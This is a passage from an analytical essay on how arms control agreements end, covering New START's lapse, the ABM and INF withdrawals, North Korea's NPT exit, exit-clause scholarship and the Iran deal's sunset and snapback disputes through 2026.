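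The growth of China's arsenal is the stronger argument, because it changed the situation the treaty was written for. Rubio said the Chinese stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads, and he expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. RUSI cites an American intelligence estimate of 1,500 by 2035. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that the United States needs a modest upload to cover the growing number of targets in China. The ceiling of 1,550 seemed sufficient against Russia alone but may look too low to a planner who must consider fighting both countries.

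But this is a reason to change the ceiling eventually and does not show that the United States had to give it up in February 2026. China's 600 warheads are its entire stockpile, whereas the US limit of 1,550 covered only deployed warheads. Putin's offer was for one year, and Washington could have abandoned an informal promise at any time. Vaynman doubts that uploading would help even in the longer run, since Russia and China could respond by adding warheads. Thomas Countryman, chairman of the Arms Control Association, wants China in a future agreement but warned that making its participation a precondition could become an excuse for doing nothing with Russia.

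The RUSI paper argues that both sides of this debate pay too much attention to the treaty. It says the treaty depended on a brief period of good relations and a balance involving only two countries, so its collapse was unsurprising once those conditions had gone. This explains well why the United States and Russia had no successor ready. It explains the timing less well, since the same conditions had been deteriorating for years while both governments largely kept to the ceilings.

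### If New START had been permanent

The war in Ukraine and China's nuclear build-up would still have happened if New START had been a treaty of unlimited duration. Putin's stated reasons for suspending it in 2023 had nothing to do with its end date, so Russia would probably still have done so, and there would still have been no inspections in 2026.

New START's ceilings lapsed on 5 February 2026 because nobody acted. Had the treaty been permanent, they would have continued until one government decided to end them, gave its reasons in writing and waited three months. The United States would have had little trouble finding reasons, since its officials were already citing China's build-up and Russia's violations, and Russia's refusal of inspections may well have been a material breach.

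It is uncertain whether Trump would have taken that step. He had left the INF Treaty in his first term, which suggests that a permanent clause would not have stopped him. But his remarks about New START suggest he had no strong wish to end it. In October he liked Putin's idea, and in January he seemed indifferent to the treaty's expiry. An indifferent president can let a treaty lapse, but withdrawal requires someone to want it and defend the decision. An unlimited treaty would therefore probably have kept the ceilings legally in force somewhat longer, perhaps by months or years.

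A permanent treaty would also have had drawbacks. The United States could have remained bound for years by limits it could not fully verify, which is the situation Wright objected to. The Senate might also have rejected a permanent treaty. New START passed in 2010 with only six votes to spare, so losing a few cautious supporters would have defeated it, although nobody knows how many of them cared about its length.

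Adopting START I's rule of successive extensions would have been a smaller change. It would have let Trump and Putin renew the limits in 2026 without going back to the Senate, as Biden and Putin did in 2021. But they would still have had to agree, and Trump had not answered an offer that asked for only a year of restraint, with no legal obligation.

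## Withdrawal from treaties that had no end date

US President George W. Bush ended the ABM Treaty by giving notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and Donald Trump ended the INF Treaty the same way in February 2019. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 and again in 2003, and governments still disagree about whether it has left. The United States and North Korea both used the supreme interests clause, which American, British and Soviet negotiators devised for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

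### A clause written with China in mind

The United States and Britain first wanted the treaty banning above-ground nuclear tests to list the acceptable reasons for withdrawal. Their draft of August 1962 would have let a state withdraw if another party broke the treaty, if a state outside it conducted threatening tests, or if nobody could tell who had set off an explosion. A state wanting to leave could also have asked for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

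Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator of the NPT, write in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) that the American negotiators needed a withdrawal clause to win the Senate's consent, because China was unlikely to join and might soon begin testing nuclear weapons. China held its first test in 1964. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any state could drop an obligation that had become contrary to its supreme interests, and he wanted to avoid any wording that hinted at China. The negotiators therefore dropped both the list and the conference and settled on a general phrase about "extraordinary events".

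Article X.1 of the NPT repeats the 1963 clause and adds two requirements.

| Wording or requirement | Effect |
|---|---|
| "in exercising its national sovereignty" | Treats leaving as a right that states already have, as the Soviet Union wished |
| "if it decides" | Makes the departing state the judge of its own case |
| "extraordinary events" | Requires something out of the ordinary, without listing what counts |
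| "related to the subject matter of this Treaty" | Rules out unrelated grievances, such as a trade dispute |
| "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" | Requires serious harm that has already happened |
| Three months' notice to all other parties | Gives them time to respond |
| Notice to the UN Security Council as well | Added for the NPT |
| A statement of the extraordinary events | Added for the NPT |

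The withdrawal clause covers events that already "have jeopardized" a state's interests. In 1967 Brazil proposed letting a state leave over circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" its interests, but found little support. Nigeria wanted to let a state leave if another country's refusal to join upset the balance of power in its region. Burma wanted to add the nuclear powers' failure to disarm as a ground for withdrawal. None of these proposals changed the text.

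Brazil and Romania also objected to the new requirements. Brazil thought the Security Council should have no role in the workings of a treaty, particularly since some Council members might not be parties to it. Romania thought a government's reasons for withdrawing concerned only that government. The Soviet delegate replied that the Council should hear the reasons from the withdrawing state itself, since a withdrawal could affect international security.

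The ABM and INF treaties also required a statement of reasons, but not notice to the Security Council.

Lawyers disagree about how much the clause restrains a state that wants to leave. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the NPT allows the Security Council to review and judge a state's grounds for withdrawing, but not to veto the withdrawal. Bunn and Timerbaev think the Council could delay or even prevent a withdrawal by using its separate powers under the UN Charter to deal with threats to peace. That would take nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. The five states with a veto are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, so any of them could block action against itself or a state it chose to protect.

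American officials have interpreted the withdrawal clause in different ways. While negotiating the NPT, they emphasized violations by other parties as grounds for leaving, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk also mentioned the dissolution of NATO. At the 2005 review conference, the United States called withdrawal a "sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev object that this ignores the conditions on withdrawal that the United States had helped write.

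### How much notice treaties require

Most treaty exit clauses do not require a state to give a reason for leaving. Helfer describes the typical notice as a letter of two or three paragraphs that names the treaty and the date of departure. Arms control treaties are among the few that require an explanation.

The six months' notice required for withdrawal from the ABM and INF treaties was ordinary, while the three months in the NPT and New START is short. Helfer, drawing partly on Koremenos and Nau's 2010 study, reports that the usual notice period is 12 or six months. That study, *Exit, No Exit*, found exit clauses in 60 per cent of the 142 agreements it covered.

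The figures are similar in the later sample of 234 agreements. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 70 per cent of them have withdrawal provisions. Only 13 lack a withdrawal provision, a fixed term and also an escape clause, which lets a state set aside an obligation without leaving the agreement. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez 2016) reports that notice periods differ from the Vienna Convention's 12-month default in more than half of the sample. Koremenos takes such variation as evidence that negotiators choose the length deliberately rather than copy standard wording.

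A long notice period discourages states from leaving a treaty to exploit the others' restraint, because the departing state must still comply while the others prepare for its absence. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) cites Koremenos and Nau for this argument.

If a state has prepared to deploy a banned weapon on the day its withdrawal takes effect, and its rival needs two years from the notice of withdrawal to respond, three months' notice leaves the rival exposed for 21 months and a year's notice for 12. Arms control treaties therefore seem to need longer notice periods than most agreements, but a government that fears for its survival also has more reason than most to insist on being able to leave quickly, and it may refuse to join if it cannot.

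Some treaties in other fields limit withdrawal more strictly than arms control treaties do. Withdrawal from the 1949 Geneva Conventions, on the treatment of war victims, takes a year, and a state at war cannot complete it until peace returns. Many investment treaties continue to protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. By contrast, the supreme interests clause in arms control treaties lets a state withdraw even when tension is most severe.

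### The ABM Treaty

The United States sent notice of its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine on 13 December 2001. In the notice, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, it gave two main reasons: states and other groups were acquiring or seeking weapons of mass destruction, and several states were developing long-range missiles that could deliver them. It concluded that it had to protect its whole territory, its forces abroad and its allies with missile defences that the treaty prohibited.

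The notice did not accuse Russia of anything. Bush called the treaty a relic of Cold War hostility and referred to the terrorist attacks of 11 September, three months earlier. These reasons fit the clause loosely. The attacks showed that some groups would kill Americans on a large scale, but the attackers had used airliners, which missile defences would not have stopped. North Korea's and Iran's missile programmes were closer to the treaty's subject, but they had been developing for years and were hardly sudden.

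President Vladimir Putin replied the same day in a statement that Russia's ambassador circulated at the UN. According to *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 2001), Putin accepted that the United States had the right to withdraw but called the decision "mistaken". He said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to overcome missile defences. He also disclosed that Washington had persistently proposed a joint withdrawal. Russia had refused, and the United States had to take responsibility for the decision alone.

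The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June 2002, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal. The Arms Control Association noted that there was little protest, even from Moscow, and suggested that Russia did not expect a national missile defence soon. But the treaty had blocked work that was ready to start. The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002) includes an article by the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, announcing that construction of interceptor silos in Alaska would begin two days after the treaty ended.

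On 14 June 2002 Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. That treaty, signed in 1993, would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed warheads and banned land-based intercontinental missiles with more than one warhead, but it never entered into force. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, explains that Russia ratified it in 2000 on the condition that the United States approve a package of agreements, some of them clarifying the ABM Treaty. Russia had also warned that American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for abandoning START II.

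Boese considers the Russian declaration more symbolic than substantive. Three weeks earlier, the two presidents had signed the Moscow Treaty, which set a lower ceiling of 2,200 warheads. But the new treaty left out the ban on multiple warheads, which Bush's father said in 1992 covered "the most destabilizing strategic weapons". Russia could now keep its old multiple-warhead missiles in service, which was cheaper than building enough single-warhead ones to match the American force.

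Ahlström found in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties* that the United States suffered no negative consequences for leaving the ABM Treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev suggest that there was one, since the United States probably agreed to the Moscow Treaty partly in return for Russia's restrained response. The timing supports them. When Bush announced the withdrawal, he offered reductions only as an American pledge, while Putin asked for legally binding ones, and five months later Bush signed the Moscow Treaty.

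### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the ban, and in 2017 it identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres.

The American case depended on comparing two sets of tests. According to Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile ground launcher. The United States concluded that Russia had a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

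Routine inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, but they could not easily have settled this dispute, because a missile's range is not visible from the outside. In January 2019 Russia put what it described as the missile's container on display in Moscow. American officials declined to attend because viewing it would not reveal the missile's range.

The United States also complained that China had never joined the treaty and was free to build the missiles it banned, a problem that inspections could not have resolved. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. Trump cited both Russia and China when he announced at a political rally in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. In *The Crumbling Architecture of Arms Control*,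 Smith (2018) saw the announcement as confirmation that US-Russian arms control as a whole was breaking down.

In December the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the withdrawal on 1 February 2019. Russia responded the next day with what Forss calls an equivalent decision (*The breakdown of nuclear arms control and its implications*). The treaty ended on 2 August.

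The INF Treaty's six-month notice period restrained the United States less than intended, because the United States also suspended its obligations from 2 February 2019 on the ground that Russia was in material breach. Russia suspended its own obligations in response. On 18 August, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

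Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges unless American ones appeared in the same regions. NATO did not find the offer credible because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. The Russian foreign ministry ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025, citing American launchers in Europe, the Philippines and Australia. The moratorium included no right of inspection, like the promises that followed the expiry of SALT I, but unlike them it was never mutual, and the two sides disagreed from the start about whether Russia was keeping it.

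The treaty's lack of an end date had little to do with either complaint behind the American withdrawal. A fixed term would have given the two countries an occasion to renegotiate, but it would not have brought in China, which did not want to give up most of its missiles.

### North Korea and the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept IAEA inspections until 1992. The inspectors soon concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to visit other sites nearby, and North Korea refused. After the IAEA's board backed the inspectors, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993.

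North Korea gave two reasons for withdrawing, the American-South Korean military exercise Team Spirit and a "lack of impartiality" among the inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev reject both. The exercise was one of many, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They also doubt that the complaint about inspectors related to the treaty's subject matter. Their second objection is weaker, because inspections were part of the NPT's bargain. Even so, a request to see more sites did not obviously threaten North Korea's supreme interests.

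North Korea did not offer to admit inspectors during the three months of notice, although the treaty still bound it. China would not support compulsory measures in the Security Council, which only called on North Korea to allow inspections. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the two countries concluded the Agreed Framework, which limited North Korea's production of plutonium.

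That arrangement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It reasoned that 89 days of notice had passed in 1993, so only one remained.

This calculation works only if a state can suspend its notice of withdrawal and resume it ten years later. If North Korea's 1993 suspension in fact cancelled the notice, it had to give a new three months' notice in 2003. The NPT has no provision for suspending a notice, and the Vienna Convention provides only for revoking one. North Korea's reading also undercuts the purpose of notice, which is to give other governments time to respond, because they can do little in a single day.

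This objection matters less now because, if the 2003 announcement counts as a new notice, its three months ran out that April. The objection to North Korea's reasons has not weakened with time, but it depends on whether anyone other than the departing state may judge them. In 2003 North Korea also complained that Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and was planning to attack it. Bunn and Timerbaev point out that North Korea could not rely on these newer fears while also claiming to complete the 1993 notice, which did not mention them.

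Governments have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT took effect. Boutherin's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Withdrawal Clause* treats it as effective in 2003. In 2005 the leaders of the G8, a group of major economies that then included Russia, called on North Korea to return to "full compliance with the NPT", which implied that it was still a party. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chairman took custody of North Korea's nameplate so that delegates would not have to decide whether it belonged on the table. The usual count of 191 parties includes North Korea.

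The ambiguity over North Korea's status is convenient for the other parties. If they agreed that it had left, they would be accepting that a state can break the treaty and then leave on a day's notice. If they ruled that it was still a party, they would have to explain why a member had nuclear weapons and they could do nothing about it.

Ahlström, writing soon after the withdrawal, found no negative consequences for North Korea either. In 2003 China and Russia preferred negotiations, and China would probably have vetoed any Security Council order. The Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, and demanded that the country retract its withdrawal.

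North Korea's departure led other governments to look for ways to make leaving the NPT less rewarding. In 2005 the European Union proposed that nuclear plants and materials acquired for peaceful use should stay under inspection after a state withdrew, and that the state should stop using anything it had obtained from abroad. A UN panel had already recommended that any notice of withdrawal should trigger an immediate check on the state's compliance. The 2005 review conference failed without adopting any of the proposals before it. According to Ford, a joint paper by the United States and South Korea in 2008 called on all countries to end nuclear cooperation with a state that left.

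These measures would leave the right to withdraw intact but deny a departing state the benefits it gained as a member. They would have had limited effect on North Korea, which by 2003 could mine its own uranium and build its own reactors. They would have more effect on a state that relied on imported fuel or equipment.

### Withdrawal, breach and expiry compared

| | Withdrawal | Secret breach | Expiry |
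|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must do | Announce it, give reasons and comply during the notice period | Hide it | Nothing |
| Cost to the state | Criticism, and possibly concessions to limit the damage | Little until others discover it, then distrust and possible retaliation | Shared by all the parties, so no one state takes the blame |
| Warning to others | Three or six months | None until discovery | Years |
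| Does the treaty survive? | Usually, if it has many parties; no, if it has two | Yes, until others respond by ending or leaving it | No |

A fixed expiry date gives by far the longest warning of when a treaty might end. In 2011, everyone could know when New START's first term would end, but not what either country would do afterwards. A notice of withdrawal comes much later but usually reveals more about a country's plans. The American notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001 named the kind of system that the United States intended to build.

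A two-party treaty cannot survive a withdrawal because each side makes its promise in exchange for the other's. When the United States left the INF Treaty, Russia no longer had an American commitment in return for its own. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were also parties as successors to the Soviet Union, but they were on the same side of the exchange as Russia, and an agreement among those four states would have served little purpose. When North Korea announced its departure from the NPT, South Korea and Japan still had promises from each other, from China and from more than 180 other states. Neither withdrew, although their security had worsened.

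A treaty with many parties usually survives withdrawals, but drafters can make it end when members leave, as a two-party treaty does. Helfer mentions a convention on women's political rights that ends if withdrawals leave fewer than six parties. He also cites a view that the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, once in force, would end if one of the states whose membership it requires left.

Helfer argues that exit clauses encourage states to leave openly instead of cheating. The United States left openly in 2002, withdrawing from the ABM Treaty before it built anything the treaty banned. North Korea broke its NPT obligations before it announced its withdrawal. If the American account of the 9M729 missile is right, Russia also chose to cheat on the INF Treaty rather than leave it. Cheating would have kept the United States bound while Russia built the missile, whereas a Russian withdrawal would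 have freed both countries. An easy exit therefore removes the need to cheat only if a state doesn't mind its rivals being freed too.

### Is unlimited duration an empty promise?

Critics of permanent treaties can point out that the ABM Treaty never committed a party for more than six months ahead. A party could give notice of withdrawal on any day, and it alone judged whether its reasons were sufficient. On this view, "unlimited duration" means a six-month commitment that keeps renewing until a party gives notice.

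States can withdraw from fixed-term treaties as well as from those with no end date. SALT I, START I and New START all had withdrawal clauses, so an end date only gave each of them a second way to end. The United States also left the 2015 Iran deal in 2018, years before its main limits were due to lapse. Drafters therefore have to decide whether a treaty that states can leave should also expire on a set date.

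The usual defence of permanent treaties is that they cannot lapse through inaction, as New START did, because a state must choose to leave, explain its decision and take responsibility for it. The need to choose is the strongest part of this defence. The ABM Treaty lasted nearly 30 years and the INF Treaty 31, about twice as long as START I or New START. Two treaties are weak evidence, and governments may make treaties permanent when they already expect the limits to suit them for a long time. But the ABM Treaty outlasted at least one unsympathetic president. If it had been limited to 15 years, the maximum for New START, it would have expired in 1987, when Ronald Reagan was promoting a national missile defence. Reagan never withdrew from the treaty, but he might well have declined to renew it.

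Ahlström found that the duty to explain a withdrawal did not moderate either the United States in 2001 or North Korea in 2003, and he thought neither had given persuasive reasons. The duty is easy to meet, since any capable foreign ministry can write a statement citing extraordinary events. The statement is more useful to the other parties, who can hold a government to the reasons it gave, as Bunn and Timerbaev do with North Korea's 1993 notice.

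The blame a government risks by withdrawing has varied with its circumstances. The United States tried to share responsibility for ending the ABM Treaty by proposing a joint withdrawal to Russia. When it left the INF Treaty in 2019, it blamed Russia's violation, and its NATO allies supported it. North Korea already had few allies to lose when it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The prospect of blame probably restrains a government with allies and a reputation to protect more than an isolated one, and it does not restrain a government that believes leaving is popular at home.

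An indefinite term therefore keeps a treaty from lapsing through neglect but does little to stop a government determined to leave. Negotiators could make withdrawal harder by requiring a longer notice period or including obligations that outlast withdrawal, but this would also make the treaty harder to ratify. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) describes the same tension between making agreements last and making them acceptable at home.

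## Restrictions that end on a condition

Some restrictions end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. For example, a restriction might end once inspectors find that a country's nuclear programme is peaceful. Meeting the condition can end the restriction, which a review conference cannot do. Someone other than the restricted state must normally confirm that the condition has been met, whereas a state can decide for itself to withdraw.

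Drafters who use a condition have to answer three questions:

1. What is the condition?
2. Who certifies it?
3. What happens if nobody ever meets it?

In 1995 the UN Security Council decided that certain sanctions would end a fixed time after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords, which was easy to confirm. In 1999 the Council set a very different condition for ending some sanctions on the Taliban. The Secretary-General had to report that they had handed over Osama bin Laden to a country that had indicted him. As the American law professor Jean Galbraith (2015) notes in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, bin Laden's death made that condition impossible to meet.

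### The Iran deal's end dates

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015 set both dates and conditions for ending restrictions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions. The JCPOA was a political agreement, not a treaty. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015) endorsed it and contained binding decisions on UN sanctions.

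Most of the limits concerned enrichment, which uses spinning centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. Power stations typically need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons about 90 per cent. The UN restrictions ran from Adoption Day (18 October 2015), when the deal took effect, and Iran's nuclear limits generally ran from Implementation Day (16 January 2016), when the first sanctions relief began. The following schedule uses these dates, which come from Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

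| Restriction | Length | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|
| Council approval for sales of major conventional arms to Iran | 5 years, or the IAEA's "broader conclusion" if earlier | October 2020 |
| UN restrictions on ballistic missiles | 8 years, or the broader conclusion if earlier | October 2023 |
| No more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years | January 2031 |
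| A stockpile of no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment at the Fordow site | 15 years | January 2031 |
| IAEA surveillance of centrifuge rotors | 20 years | January 2036 |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

The centrifuge limits were to loosen gradually. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could make two advanced types of centrifuge, up to 200 of each a year, but without rotors, the parts that spin. After the tenth year it could make complete ones.

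### "Whichever is earlier"

Transition Day was to come eight years after Adoption Day, or when the IAEA reported its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities, "whichever is earlier". To reach that conclusion, the IAEA must find no sign that a state has diverted declared nuclear material or has undeclared material or activities.

*Annex V*, the deal's implementation plan, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists what each side would then do. The EU would lift many of its remaining sanctions. The US government would ask Congress to repeal sanctions that the president had only waived, and Iran would seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections. Until then, a new American president could restore the sanctions simply by ending the waivers.

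The effect of a condition depends heavily on how drafters combine it with a date. The table shows when an eight-year restriction would end under four possible rules.

| Rule | Condition met in year 6 | Condition met in year 12 | Condition never met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date alone | Year 8 | Year 8 | Year 8 |
| Date or condition, whichever is earlier | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 8 |
| Date or condition, whichever is later | Year 8 | Year 12 | No end |
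| Condition alone | Year 6 | Year 12 | No end |

Under the JCPOA, the IAEA's broader conclusion could bring Transition Day forward but could not delay it. The limits on centrifuges, enrichment and the stockpile did not depend on the broader conclusion. Iran could therefore reach Transition Day earlier by cooperating, but the condition would not prolong any restriction if Iran did not cooperate.

The deal set a much stricter condition at the start. Iran received no major sanctions relief until the IAEA had verified a list of physical steps, including storing excess centrifuges and filling the core vessel of the Arak reactor with concrete. Inspectors could count the centrifuges and look at the concrete, and Iran met the condition within three months of Adoption Day. A broader conclusion is much harder to reach because it requires confidence that nothing is hidden anywhere in the country.

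The IAEA had not reached that conclusion by October 2023, and Iran had been exceeding the nuclear limits since 2019. The UN missile restrictions expired anyway, because the resolution ended them automatically. The EU's own sanctions would end only if the EU decided to lift them, and it kept them in place.

### How snapback worked

Termination Day was due on 18 October 2025, ten years after Adoption Day. All the provisions of Resolution 2231 would then end, and the Security Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme. Until that day, any state in the deal could start the "snapback" process to restore the old UN sanctions.

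The state first had to notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it adopted none, the terms of six earlier resolutions would apply again. Because the vote was on continuing the relief, a single veto would bring the sanctions back. Russia and China, which could have vetoed new sanctions, could not block the return of the old ones. Galbraith explains that the negotiators insisted on this because they could not be sure of getting the votes for new sanctions later.

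Snapback was itself a condition for ending Iran's sanctions relief. The complaining state judged whether the condition was met, and needed only to believe that Iran's breach was significant. Galbraith thought this threshold protected Iran against arbitrary use of snapback "with little room to spare". She considered such a low threshold worthwhile for the Iran deal but recommended higher ones for most future resolutions.

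The threat of snapback was more useful than snapback itself. Snapback restored all the old UN sanctions at once, so it was a poor response to a small violation, and Iran had said it would treat their return as grounds to stop carrying out the deal. The Europeans could therefore use it only once, and they had to do so before October 2025.

### The quarrel over the sunsets

Critics called the end dates "sunsets" and argued that Iran could wait for them. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made this case to the US Congress in March 2015, during the talks. He wanted the restrictions to stay until Iran stopped its aggression against its neighbours, its support for terrorism and its threats to destroy Israel. This was a proposal for condition-based termination, but he did not say who would certify that Iran had changed.

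In January 2018 President Donald Trump demanded limits on Iran's nuclear programme with no expiry date and gave the European governments until May to agree on changes. Their talks with Washington failed, largely over the expiry dates. When he withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May, he called its sunset provisions "totally unacceptable". He did so despite Iran's verified compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*. At that point, the first of the main nuclear limits was not due to end for almost eight years.

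Trump also objected that the deal did not restrict Iran's missile programme or its support for armed groups abroad, so he might have left even if the nuclear limits had been permanent. But the sunsets gave opponents an objection that Iran could not address by complying, because they were worried about what it could lawfully do after 2031.

Defenders of the deal replied that its most important promises had no end date. Iran reaffirmed that it would never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", a pledge the NPT already made binding. It also promised, without a time limit, not to do certain work useful for designing a bomb, such as computer simulations of nuclear explosions. Its commitment to tell the IAEA about new nuclear facilities as soon as it decided to build them would last as long as its basic inspection agreement. The Additional Protocol had no end date either.

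This reply is accurate but only partly answers the objection. The permanent promises covered weapons and inspections, while the expiring limits determined how quickly Iran could make enough material for a bomb if it broke those promises. After 2031, inspectors would still have been able to report a violation, but other governments might have had much less time to respond.

After the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran stopped keeping its permanent commitments as well as the dated ones. It exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits in July 2019, more than eleven years before they were due to end. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on early notice of new facilities, both of which were permanent.

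### A deadline in October 2025

An approaching end date had already caused one crisis in the Security Council. The restrictions on arms sales were due to end in October 2020, and that August the Council rejected an American proposal to extend them. The United States then tried to trigger snapback, more than two years after leaving the deal. It argued, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not change its rights under the resolution. Most Council members rejected this argument, and the restrictions expired on schedule.

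Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim because they were still in the deal. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*, snapback was available only until 18 October 2025. With a 30-day waiting period, they had to give notice by mid-September. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. Iran did not accept these terms, and the three countries gave notice on 28 August.

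On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, Russia and China proposed to "technically extend" the ten-year term until 18 April 2026, according to the draft text in the Jewish Virtual Library. Their proposal also received four votes, and the Western governments consider the old sanctions to have returned on 27 September.

The deadline seems to have determined when the Europeans acted. Iran had been breaking the limits for six years, and the Europeans gave notice seven weeks before they would have lost the power to restore the sanctions. The American and Israeli attacks of June 2025 could also explain the timing, because Iran then restricted inspections and the fate of its enriched uranium became uncertain. But without an October deadline, the three governments could have kept the option of restoring sanctions while they negotiated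 over inspections.

Iran argued that the Europeans had acted unlawfully by going to the Council without first using the deal's own dispute procedure, which could take up to 35 days. The Europeans considered it enough that they had opened that procedure in January 2020. In a letter published by Iran's Foreign Ministry, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called any revival of the old resolutions "null and void". Iran also cited a document from a meeting of the 121-member Non-Aligned Movement that supported ending the resolution on schedule.

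Which side is right under Resolution 2231 depends on whether the European notice was valid. If it was, the old sanctions returned in September and Termination Day never happened, because the resolution cancels it if snapback has taken place. If the notice was not valid, the resolution expired on 18 October, ending the UN restrictions. The resolution does not specify who should decide whether the notice was valid.

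The dispute continued through 2026. In June the United States, Britain, France and five other governments called on all states to apply the restored sanctions (Arab News, 2026, *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*). By August the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on leaders for its committees (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). In September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council for non-compliance. Russia and China still opposed reviving the sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

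On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to renew the mandate of the experts who would monitor the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* quotes the American complaint that they wanted "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities". Under snapback, they could not veto the return of the sanctions, but enforcement depended on further Council decisions that they could still veto.

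### Would a condition have worked better?

The sanctions resolutions that the UN Security Council adopted against Iran from 2006 had no end date. They were to end when the Council determined that Iran had met its demands, so any permanent member could keep them in force indefinitely by veto. Iran therefore had good reason in 2015 to insist on dates that no rival government could postpone. If snapback was valid, the terms of the earlier resolutions apply again.

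The strongest alternative would have been to keep the limits on enrichment until a set date or the IAEA's broader conclusion, whichever came later. That would have answered the complaint that Iran could wait out the deal without satisfying inspectors. If Iran had delayed the conclusion by refusing to cooperate, it would have prolonged its own restrictions. No single government could have vetoed the lifting of the limits, since the deal relied on an IAEA report rather than a Security Council vote. But a hostile government could still have given the agency new allegations about secret sites each time the agency came close to a conclusion, and Iran would have feared this.

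The condition also did not address the critics' main worry, that a country could gain the ability to produce material for a bomb quickly. A country can keep all its nuclear material in peaceful use, earn the broader conclusion honestly and, once the limits end, build thousands of advanced centrifuges. The IAEA can reconsider its conclusion later, but that would not bring back the limits unless the agreement provided for it.

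A condition aimed at capacity would have had to limit enrichment to what Iran's power stations needed. Inspectors could have checked that, but it would have been a continuing limit rather than a test Iran could pass once. Netanyahu's test came closer to the critics' real concern, the Iranian government's intentions. But it would have been almost impossible to certify, because governments disagree about what counts as aggression or support for terrorism, and those that distrusted Iran most would have been the last to agree that it had changed.

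Replacing the dates with a condition would probably have made little difference in 2018, when Trump left the deal even though Iran was complying with it. It might have helped in 2025 if snapback had also had no expiry date, because the Europeans would not have had to choose between using it and letting it expire. It is doubtful that Iran would have signed such a deal, since under the actual text it was to be treated like any other non-nuclear-weapon state after successful implementation.

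A final date could have made a condition easier to accept. For example, the enrichment limits could have lasted at least 10 years and then continued until the IAEA reached its conclusion, up to a maximum of 25 years in total. Iran would have known the longest it might have to wait, and the other governments would have had the IAEA's conclusion to rely on if the limits ended sooner. But a government determined to wait for the limits to expire could still do so, although it would have to wait longer.

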